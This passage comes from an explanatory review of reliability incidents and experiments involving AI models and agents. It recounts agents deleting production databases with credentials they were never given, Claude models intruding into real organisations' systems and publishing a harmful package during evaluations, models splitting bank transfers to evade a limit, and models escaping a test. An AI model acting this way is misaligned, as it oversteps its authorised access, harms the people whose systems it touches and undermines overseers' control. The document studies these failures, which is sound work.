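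The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. OpenAI had foreseen this kind of failure but had no measure of how far the update had moved towards it.

### Three bugs in Anthropic's servers, August and September 2025

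*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) is Anthropic's account of how three faults in the systems that run Claude lowered the quality of its answers in late summer 2025.

The first fault appeared on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August sent far more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). At its peak, it affected 0.18% of requests to the model through Amazon's cloud and less than 0.0004% of those through Google's.

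About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Even a low error rate per request can affect many users. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one error. The actual chances weren't independent because the routing was "sticky". After one request reached a wrong server, the user's later ones probably did too. Some people therefore had poor service for hours while colleagues using the same model had no trouble. Before the full postmortem, Anthropic's status notice had described the affected share of Sonnet 4 requests as "a small percentage" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

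On 25 August, a configuration mistake on servers with Google's TPU chips introduced a second fault. Affected models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or made obvious errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third fault had been hidden for months. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the surrounding software chooses among the most likely ones. Parts of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and other parts used 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped. In December 2024 engineers added a workaround for one form of the problem. They removed it in a rewrite on 26 August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the root cause. The workaround had also been masking a different bug, in a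 fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The method was supposed to risk missing only very unlikely tokens, but in certain configurations it returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and thought it probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, though its engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

Benchmarks and safety evaluations didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

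InfoQ quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests and Anthropic's plan to rely more on evaluations. His criticism is fair for the third fault, since a unit test could easily check that the most likely token survives the selection. Such a test might still have missed the bug, which appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were switched on.

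Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations that would run continuously on the systems that serve customers. Seven months later, its evaluations initially missed the Claude Code problems. Those faults were in the harness, so an evaluation that sent requests straight to the model would not have detected them. The miss therefore doesn't show that the new evaluations failed at their purpose.

### Complaints without a single cause

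OpenAI received a similar wave of complaints about its coding agent, Codex, in autumn 2025 and found no large defect behind them. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a team spent a week solely on proposing and testing possible explanations. Neither staff use nor the main product statistics had shown a problem.

The team found several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. A bug in the code that constrains the model's output made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. When a conversation grew too long, the harness replaced it with a summary, and performance fell with each summary in a session. More sessions used this feature over time, so the average user's experience could get worse without any new fault.

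One finding was an interaction failure. When the model could not apply an edit to a file, it sometimes deleted the file and recreated it with the right contents. This worked unless a user interrupted the agent between the two steps, in which case the file was lost.

The team also found that a change to OpenAI's software had been adding two extra line breaks around the description of the model's tools, and concluded that the line breaks did not affect performance. The principle that "changing anything changes everything" is a reason to check such details, though most turn out not to matter. Checking is easier when there are fewer details to check, and the team removed more than 60 feature flags during the investigation.

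### Incident records from Microsoft and OpenAI

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. It compares hundreds of thousands of incidents related to generative AI with an equal number from other cloud services.

| | Generative AI services | Other services |
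|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people detected, not automatic monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate (Microsoft withheld the real units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

These figures describe an early period, when almost half of the AI services (45.9%) were still in development or preview and many of their monitors had been adapted from other services. Poor answers are harder for a monitor to detect than errors and delays. In a closer study of severe incidents, 14.5% involved invalid output, such as low-quality answers or a malfunctioning content filter.

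The Microsoft researchers traced 6.3% of the severe incidents to cross-system bugs, which engineers could fix only by changing several services. This probably underestimates interaction failures, because the researchers assigned each incident only one root cause and attributed another 6.4% to configuration updates, some of which made one component incompatible with others. The 6.3% isn't comparable with the 20% that Tang and colleagues found in public cloud reports, because Tang's team looked specifically for mismatched interactions, while the Microsoft team sorted incidents by where the fault lay.

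A later Microsoft study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), classified a narrower set of incidents, all 156 high-severity ones between April and June 2025 on a platform that runs AI models for customers. About 60% began in the inference engine, the software that loads a model and produces its answers, mostly because requests timed out or resources ran out. Monitors detected 74% of the incidents, and 96% affected only a single endpoint, the address at which customers reach a model. Detection may have improved since the earlier study, but the two sets of incidents differ too much to establish that.

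Some of the timeouts were interaction failures. On long tasks, the customer-facing part of the system timed out and reported an error, while the servers behind it went on to finish the job. Sending the answer in pieces as the model produced it kept the connection open. For one customer, the share of requests that failed this way fell from 2.72% to 0.47% in a month.

All 156 incidents in the study are listed under error codes. The Claude Code failures produced no error codes, since each reply arrived normally, so such a table would have omitted them. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute about 3% of incidents to invalid output, but this figure is little help in estimating how often answers get worse without an error.

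Besides failures that are hard to notice, ordinary configuration failures still occur. On 2 June 2026, a configuration change at OpenAI overloaded shared infrastructure, including a component that helps enforce customers' request limits. OpenAI (2026) explains that Codex requests then failed as if customers had exceeded those limits. On 25 July, a configuration update was incompatible with the running version of an internal service, and logins failed across ChatGPT and other products. Engineers reversed the update within an hour. According to OpenAI's July write-up, a bug in the deployment system then stopped a block on the update from working, and an automatic process reinstalled the update about an hour and a half later.

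### Signals before release and signals in use

Before two of these releases, the company had a warning and went ahead. Anthropic had measured a small loss from lowering reasoning effort, and OpenAI knew its testers were uneasy. More of the same testing would not have helped much, because it was hard to decide how much weight to give a small loss or a vague impression.

The harm from the length limit could have been measured before release, since the evaluation that later exposed it needed no customer data, but nobody had measured it. OpenAI could also have measured sycophancy before release, and added tests for it afterwards.

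Anthropic later gave the code that caused the caching bug to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could read the other relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is only modest evidence that the bug was foreseeable, because Opus 4.7 wasn't released until three weeks after the bug, the engineers already knew which code to show it, and Anthropic doesn't report how often Opus 4.7 raises false alarms on sound code. A test that replayed old conversations would have caught the bug only if it also reproduced the hour-long pauses.

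Other signals could appear only in use. Tests of Anthropic's routing before 29 August 2025 could not have measured the effect of the load-balancing change that engineers made that day. Developers also have to observe customers to learn how many leave sessions idle or go through several summaries in one session. Complaints are good evidence if engineers can connect them to a cause. OpenAI's improved feedback command let the Codex team trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had processed it. In 2025, Anthropic had no clear way to link complaints to recent changes, and it has since adopted slower rollouts for changes that might reduce quality.

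All of this relies on people watching the agent work. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ wrote that a person at the keyboard notices a drop in quality and corrects for it, while in an automated pipeline the drop goes unnoticed "until 3 tasks downstream".

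## Incidents with agents in business systems

An agent with access to a company's live systems can do lasting damage before anyone checks its work. Accounts of such incidents usually come from the company that suffered the loss, the supplier it blames, or journalists with leaked documents, and these accounts often conflict.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the loss of that database to 24 April 2026, a Friday. The agent responsible was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

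1. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing.
2. It met a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the unit of storage that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an API token, which works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
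4. The token also allowed every other operation, including deletion. The agent used it to send Railway one request.
5. Railway's API, the interface through which programs give it commands, deleted the production volume (the live one) immediately and without asking for confirmation. The backups went too, as far as Crane could see.

The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of these customers. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

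In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the incident. It matches Crane's account on the found token and the single request but differs on other points.

| | Crane, about 30 hours after the deletion | Abdelwahab, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Every Railway token has full powers | Narrower tokens existed, but this one had the widest access, and the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious |
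| Backups | Stored in the same volume and deleted with it | Only appeared to be unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate copies offsite |
| Outcome | Three months of data lost, with no answer from Railway on recovery | All data recovered |

The timing explains much of the disagreement, since Crane could not have known that Railway would recover the data. Crane and Railway are each partly right about tokens. Railway says its narrower tokens limit a program to one workspace, project or environment, and a token restricted to staging would presumably have prevented the deletion. But apart from a separate scheme for third-party apps, Railway describes no token that can only manage domains, which is the kind PocketOS needed.

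The model contributed to the incident by treating deletion as a repair and using a credential that nobody had given it for the task. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution about details that the chatbot reported itself, which is sensible because a model can write a plausible but inaccurate explanation of a mistake. One rule the agent quoted prohibited destructive git commands, which act on stored versions of code. Deleting a volume goes against the spirit of that rule but isn't covered by its wording.

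Railway's API worked as documented. It treated any request with a valid token as deliberate, which suits a deployment script because its author has decided in advance what it will do. Railway's dashboard, which people use, held deletions for 48 hours so that users could change their minds. The agent could misjudge a situation as a person can, but it had a script's access and used the API, which had no undo. The incident was therefore largely an interaction failure, although someone who reads PocketOS's rules as forbidding the deletion could fairly call it a component failure of the model.

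People at Railway already knew that deletions through the API could not be undone. On 13 April, eleven days earlier, a customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same API command while trying to fix a database that would not start. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), an employee replied that the API bypassed the 48-hour window and that the deletion was permanent. The customer describes the mistake as their own and doesn't mention an agent, so the interface was dangerous for people too. Yet when Crane posted about his loss, Railway's chief executive replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible".

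Agents had also deleted live databases before. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent from the software company Replit did so in July 2025 despite an explicit freeze on changes. Both parts of the PocketOS failure were therefore known types of problem, but PocketOS did not know that its domain token could delete a volume, the one fact that connected them.

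Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API. The recovery also depended on how the agent deleted the data. In a later support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data from inside a database asked for the same recovery. The customer was told that the cases were very different because PocketOS's agent had deleted the volume through Railway's own infrastructure, where Railway keeps safeguards. If the agent had found a database password instead of a Railway token, the data might have been much harder to recover.

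### Amazon's retail outages, March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not complete purchases or see prices and account details. This was one of four high-severity incidents in a single week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site's infrastructure, asked engineers to attend a meeting about the incidents on 10 March.

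The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for that meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of their characteristics. It said the contributing factors included new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not fully established safeguards. Roytburg adds that, according to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions of the note, somebody removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

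On 11 March, Amazon published a reply to the Financial Times, its second public correction of the newspaper in three weeks (Quinn, 2026, *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*). Amazon said that none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also described the meeting as routine and said the newspaper had corrected some of its initial claims.

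These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The note concerned a pattern that went back to the third quarter of the previous year, while Amazon's reply covers outages from about one week. The accounts also use different categories. An engineer who changes a system on an AI tool's advice has arguably made an AI-assisted change, even if the tool wrote no code. The deletion from the note does not prove concealment, since an early draft may have been wrong.

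The Financial Times reports that Treadwell's note required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, but Amazon says reports of new approval requirements are false. Amazon doesn't identify which outage involved the AI tool, and it attributed the six-hour outage to a faulty software deployment, so nobody outside the company can safely blame that outage on the wiki.

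In the incident Amazon acknowledges, an engineer acted on advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated page. Amazon concludes that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems let a user error spread further than it should have. The point about its systems is a useful admission about permissions, but "unrelated to AI" seems too strong. Someone who opens an old wiki page may notice its date or see that it describes a retired system. A direct answer from an AI tool can hide those clues, though Amazon doesn't report what the engineer saw. Old documentation misled engineers long before AI, so this kind of failure was foreseeable, and a company could check for it by looking at the age of the pages its tools use.

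In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division lost a cost calculator for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, make changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon said the disruption was limited to one service in parts of mainland China. GeekWire reports that Amazon blamed a user error in configuring access controls, not a flaw in the tool. Wang and colleagues write that the agent inherited an engineer's elevated access and so bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. These accounts can both be true, because the access settings made the action possible and the agent chose it.

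### Tests that were connected to the real internet

In July 2026, Anthropic reported a different mismatch, between what it told its models about a test and how the test was set up. The company measures how well its models can break into computer systems through exercises in which they must find information hidden on another machine. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises involved here. Anthropic's instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, the test machines were online, and neither firm knew.

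Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which the company began after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. In six runs, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. One organisation shared its name with a fictional target. In another case, the model published a harmful software package on a public site. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

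Anthropic first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. On that reading, they were almost purely interaction failures, because the models had a false description of their surroundings and did what the exercise required. Six weeks later, Anthropic changed its assessment. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It had also tested the earlier explanation by restarting models from points within the recorded runs and changing the evidence they saw.

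If a false belief had caused the behaviour, correcting the belief should have stopped it. Clearer signs that the setting was real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the package. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A third model, used only for research, had stopped by itself once it concluded that the target was real, but it continued in most of the restarted runs.

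Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. It also regrets using what the models wrote to make strong claims about what they believed. The misconfiguration was still necessary, and Anthropic thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the test machines had been offline. But the change of view is a reason for caution about every classification in this field. Anthropic's first reading gave too little weight to the models' part even though it had full records and could rerun its models, and Crane and Amazon's critics had much less to work with.

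Anthropic had seen milder forms of both behaviours and described them before release. But it had never tested a model on an exercise that contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real and had no solution within its proper limits, and it acknowledges that its pre-release checks did not anticipate the incidents. The open connection would have been easier to find, by checking each test machine's internet access. The evidence was also in Anthropic's stored transcripts for months before anyone searched them.

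### Collections of incidents

Individual cases show how a failure happened but not whether it is typical. Several research groups have therefore collected larger numbers of failures, each using a different kind of record.

Wang and colleagues searched two public repositories of news about AI failures, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched by product name, by the tag "agentic", and for "agent" or "bot" in titles, and found 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They then read the reports behind each candidate and excluded 255 that did not involve an agent, caused no actual harm, or did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it, which left 695 incidents.

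They also checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had left out and found that 23 of them, or 8.2%, belonged in the collection. If the same share holds for all 2,775 such records, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of the relevant total. None of the 23 required a new category, which suggests that the list of categories is more complete than the count of incidents.

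The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 overlapping types of failure. The most common, which appeared in 261 incidents, was an agent going beyond what the user thought they had delegated. A person was involved at each step in 453 of the 695 incidents, and in the other 242 the agent acted by itself between points of human involvement. All 12 types occurred in both groups, but when agents acted alone, the incidents included more actions that were complete before the user knew about them. The researchers conclude that what a user can see, stop or undo depends heavily on how a company deploys the model, and they cite PocketOS as one example.

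In this collection, "interaction failure" means a breakdown between a person and an agent, not a mismatch between correctly working parts. The definition of "agent" is also broad enough to include companion chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's driver-assistance system. The collection is therefore better evidence about people's experience of AI products than about agents connected to business software.

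In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied a single system in much more depth. Wu runs a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs and models from eight providers, and wrote 22 postmortems of failures between 9 April and 2 June 2026. Each failure had reached the live system and continued for between 13 hours and 60 days while every automatic check passed.

In one case, a logging bug saved a web server's error message in a file that a model later read as source material. The model wrote a confident report about a nonexistent "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system delivered it as a routine digest. Wu counts four failures in which a model turned faulty input into believable false output, and argues that each time the model did what its developers had trained it to do, which was to write fluently from the text it received. In another failure, a program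 looked for a file in three places, but the live system kept it somewhere else. The tests had passed because Wu's test files were arranged on the same wrong assumption.

A person reading the assistant's output eventually caught about 70% of the silent failures. Wu also examined 15 incidents and found that the system's rule-based checks had prevented none of them, although checks added later would block 87% from recurring. The way the incidents were selected almost guarantees the 0%, because a failure that a check had prevented would never have reached the live system or entered the collection. Selection also explains the high share that people caught, since Wu chose failures that the automatic checks had missed. The sample is more informative about how failures happen, though Wu and an AI assistant classified the incidents themselves, without an independent reader.

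*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) studies the software that developers use to build agents. The researchers collected closed bug reports and accepted code changes from 40 popular open-source projects, then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to filter out items that were not about bugs. This left 13,602 items, of which they read only 385, drawn at random in proportion to each type of project. In a check of 68 items, the filter agreed with human judgement 85% of the time, so the 13,602 must include some items that are not faults. A bug report and the code change that fixed it may also appear as two items.

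Mismatched data formats caused 28.0% of the 385, and changes in outside software that the project relied on caused 21.9%. So about half arose where one piece of software connected to another, which is broadly consistent with what Tang and colleagues found in data-processing systems. Because the sample was random, the 28% should be within about five percentage points of the true share in the filtered set. But 234 of the 385 came from frameworks, the general toolkits for building agents, and only 37 from finished applications. Faults that occur only when a company connects an agent to its own records would seldom appear on these projects' public bug lists.

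### Why these counts are not failure rates

Like the incident database that Williams and Yampolskiy examined, the three collections count failures but not how often the systems were used. Wang and colleagues state that their figures describe the public record, not how common each failure is. They counted 453 incidents in which people were involved at each step and 242 in which the agent worked alone, but these counts don't show which arrangement fails more often per session. If the two groups had equal numbers of sessions, agents working alone would have about half the rate of reported incidents. If people were instead involved at each step in a billion sessions and agents worked alone in ten million, the rates would be about 0.45 and 24 reported incidents per million sessions, making the rate for agents working alone more than 50 times as high.

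Like the cloud postmortems, the collections miss failures that nobody noticed or thought worth reporting. Researchers could count every scheduled run in Wu's system, but they would miss failures that nobody has noticed yet, and the result would apply only to one assistant on one computer.

The rate in Anthropic's review of its tests was six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but it depends on which runs are counted. The total includes every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic doesn't report in how many of them the model met a real system while unable to finish the exercise. When the company later rebuilt that situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time. To predict failures, a company needs to know both how often its agent will meet a dangerous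 situation and what the agent will do when it meets one. How often depends on the company's own systems, so the company can't learn it from a public collection of incidents.

### Agents as first responders

Some engineers want agents to repair live systems. Most large online services keep engineers on call, who take turns being available day and night to respond to alarms. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that this arrangement is an admission that nobody can trust software to run unattended. He says agents now write most of the code, while the work of operating it has hardly changed.

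Tane proposes that agents respond to the alarms, investigate each problem, fix what they can, and call a person only when a problem is new, with the evidence already gathered. He thinks most teams should do this but expects that they won't, and he has founded a company based on the idea.

Hochstein, who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He accepts that agents will often succeed. Automation that has to handle many different conditions must be complex, and agents are complex enough to attempt the job, but the same complexity makes them hard for people to understand. He points to the OpenAI models that escaped from their test and pursued their goals in ways no reasonable colleague would, and he doubts that more capable models will behave more like people.

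He predicts that agents will one day try to repair an outage they can't handle. By the time people step in, the agents will have changed the system in several ways, and engineers will have to understand the original fault and the failed repairs together. They may also have to counteract agents that are still attempting repairs.

Both could be right, because Tane's case rests mainly on ordinary outages and Hochstein's on the worst ones. Suppose a company has 100 outages a year and its engineers fix each in an hour, for a total of 6,000 minutes. If agents fixed 95 of them in ten minutes each, the other five could last almost 17 hours each without increasing the yearly total. A company that cares about total downtime might accept that, but it should not if it could not survive a 17-hour outage.

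The dispute is over whether an agent can recognise that it should stop. The evidence so far favours Hochstein, though it doesn't come from agents on call. PocketOS's agent met a problem it did not understand and deleted a volume when it could have asked. Anthropic's research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken into a company's application, and it usually continued when Anthropic reran it. Abdelwahab writes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake, but this is a supplier's impression, not a measurement. However, it is fair to compare agents' repairs with human ones, which also go wrong. At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators cut back the pumps that were cooling the core.

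Conventional automation has already produced a mild version of Hochstein's scenario. During the AWS outage of October 2025, load balancers kept removing healthy machines until engineers switched off the automatic failover. The failover followed a fixed rule that the engineers could look up. An agent may act differently on each attempt, so engineers would also need a reliable record of what it had done. Tane's plan relies on the agent to assemble the evidence, and Wu's false report about Hugging Face is a reason to keep the raw logs as well.

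## Experiments on combined systems

Experimenters can usually rerun a system with one part removed to see whether the rest would have failed anyway, which investigators can seldom do after an incident. The clearest design runs the same request four times: with neither of two changes to the system, with each change alone, and with both. If only the run with both changes fails, and it keeps failing when repeated, the combination is the likely cause.

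A combined system can also do badly because the whole task is harder than its pieces. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on AI agents and found that skill at sub-tasks does not reliably lead to success at the whole task. In one test they cite, GPT-4 produced an acceptable travel plan only 0.6% of the time, although it met individual requirements far more often. Such a gap can arise without any interaction, because an agent that meets each of ten independent requirements 90% of the time will meet all ten only about 35% of the time.

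### Harness changes that pass separately and fail together

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the four-run design to harnesses that update themselves. An agent with such a harness saves lessons from earlier tasks in memory, rewrites its own instructions and acquires new tools, and these changes carry over to later tasks. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a schematic example, not a logged run. A rule lets every member of an authorised group use the bank accounts on file. An update to the instructions adds Bob to the group, and an update to memory adds an account called BoA. With both updates in place, Bob can use the BoA account.

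| Run | Authorised group | Accounts on file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | Without Bob | Without BoA | Safe |
| Instructions only | With Bob | Without BoA | Safe, because the account isn't there for Bob to use |
| Memory only | Without Bob | With BoA | Safe, because Bob has no access |
| Both changes | With Bob | With BoA | Bob can use BoA |

A reviewer checking the two updates separately would have approved both, and neither mentions giving Bob this account. Telephone engineers would recognise this as a feature interaction.

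All the experiments used Qwen3-32B, a model that anyone can download. The researchers generated the updates with methods from earlier work on self-improving agents and did not design any of them to cause harm. They counted a combination only if the original harness was safe and each update alone was safe and left the agent able to do its task. They then ran both updates together and inspected the tool calls and their effects.

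| Test environment | Combinations tried | Passed separately | Failed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 600 | 157 | 22 (14.0%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |

The experiments also tested updates in threes, which takes eight runs per request. In 15 of 138 cases in AgentDojo and 3 of 578 in Agent Security Bench, the agent behaved safely with each update alone and with every pair but not with all three, so testing every pair would have missed these failures.

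The request, the model and the rest of the harness stayed the same across the runs, so a harder task is unlikely to explain the failures. The percentages are much less useful, and Zhang and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate how common these failures are. All 600 AgentDojo combinations came from 60 versions of one refund-calculation request, and every pair included the same new tool, so the 22 failures could reflect only a few underlying problems.

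Chance is also hard to rule out because the paper reports no repeated runs. If the agent broke a rule in 1.5% of runs whatever its harness contained, about 19 of the 1,243 combinations that had passed three runs would fail the fourth by chance, which is the number found in Agent Security Bench. The researchers checked each record for evidence that the joint change had produced the violation, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Running each failing combination ten more times would have been more convincing.

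### A model with and without tools

Most safety tests examine what a model writes. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested whether a model that follows a rule in conversation also follows it when it can act. They simulated a bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting a payment to get around the limit. Two downloadable models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, received the same prompts and policies in three versions of the system: one with no tools, one with a working transfer tool, and one with a transfer tool that blocked prohibited payments. With 50 prompts in each of five categories, this made 1,500 runs.

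| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B violations with tools | Mistral 7B violations with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% |
| Describes the transfer as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims administrative authority | 44% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without tools, Llama never recommended a violation. A model without tools refused a request to send $2,000 as an internal correction and cited the limit, but with a working tool it sent two payments of $1,000. The paper's abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant in text, but in its results Mistral recommended violations in 2% to 18% of cases in three categories. For emergencies, Mistral's rate was 18% with or without tools.

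The contrast for Llama is striking because the wording of the task was no harder with tools, but the control is weak. A model without a transfer tool cannot make a prohibited transfer, so the experiment compares what a model wrote in one condition with what it did in another. A better control would have asked the model without tools to write out the exact transfers it would order. In the published example, the first action also differed between the blocked and unblocked versions, before any block could have had an effect, even though both versions used the same prompt and settings meant to remove randomness from the models' output. Either some randomness remained or the versions differed in a way the paper doesn't describe.

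Most of these cases are component failures, because a model that breaks a written $1,000 limit has violated its instructions. They still matter for testing combined systems, because a tester who read only the model's replies would have approved Llama for this job.

### Teams of agents, from MAST to newer models

Research on how teams of agents fail mostly starts from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Six experts read about 150 traces (records of what the agents wrote and did during a run) and sorted the failures into 14 modes. Three annotators then independently labelled 15 traces, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

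That figure covers only the 15 traces. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full set of 1,642, which came from seven multi-agent frameworks running on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Checked against the experts' labels, o1 reached a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, but they had not marked about one in six of the failures it labelled.

| MAST category | Share of labelled failures | Most common mode |
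|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating a step (15.7%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against the stated reasoning (13.2%) |
| Verification | 24% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%) |

The shares add up to 100%, so they are proportions of all labels, not of runs. An agent working alone can also repeat a step or act against its own reasoning, and the shares don't show how many of these failures a single agent would have avoided.

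*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared pairs of agents with a single agent. Each of its 652 tasks consists of two additions to the same software project. The researchers wrote a joint solution for each task to confirm that the additions were compatible. They gave both additions to one agent, or one each to two agents that could message each other, and ran the same automated tests on the finished code. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent doing all the work. The programming was the same in both conditions, so the loss came from dividing it. Messages reduced the number of conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate. Agents left direct questions unanswered, sent information too late to be useful, and broke promises about which code they would change.

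The loss persists in a newer model but seems to depend on how developers organise the pair. *Relic* (2026) reports that, on 47 of these tasks, a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent completed 26, an ordinary pair completed 13, and a pair organised differently completed 28. The second pair's lead over the single agent is too small to show that two agents are better than one, but its result shows that the ordinary pair's poor performance was avoidable. Adding a stronger adviser doesn't automatically help either. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) found that, in failed runs on a coding benchmark, agents often ignored the adviser's input when they had not chosen when to consult it.

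### Agents under company rules

In *EAIR* (October 2026), Ma, Shukla and colleagues measured what happens when agents with different roles share a company's rules. They built five simulated workflows and ran each with ten models from seven developers, including GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They did 1,158 runs in total, with 1,020 in the main experiments and 138 in two follow-up comparisons.

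| Workflow | Failure | Runs with the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Several service agents compensate one customer | Payments within each agent's limit together exceed the company's cap | 47 of 60 (78%) |
| One agent asks a specialist agent for confidential records | Restricted information reaches a person who may not see it | 70 of 90 (78%) |
| Agents choose a reviewer for a contract | The contract bypasses the reviewer who has the relevant policy | 149 of 240 (62%) |
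| A discount request passes through summaries and sales records | The customer's email misstates whether the company has approved or submitted it | 38 of 150 (25%) |
| A reviewer investigates an incident that a powerful vice-president blames on a supplier | The reviewer wrongly blames the supplier | 24 of 120 (20%) |

The supplier case has the best comparison. When an intern, rather than the vice-president, made the same claim about the same incident, the reviewer wrongly blamed the supplier in only 2 of 120 runs, so the relationship between the roles changed the result. Reviewers also opened fewer pieces of evidence when the vice-president made the claim. A follow-up of 48 runs tried to separate the effect of the vice-president's title from that of power over the reviewer. Power seemed to matter more, but the sample was too small to be sure.

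In the contract case, the team detected the decisive problem less often than the same models did working alone. Removing time pressure improved the team's results more than any other change tested, so part of the effect came from harder conditions. In the compensation cap case, the researchers varied the pressure to perform but not the number of agents, so the 78% doesn't show how often one agent handling every contact would have exceeded the cap.

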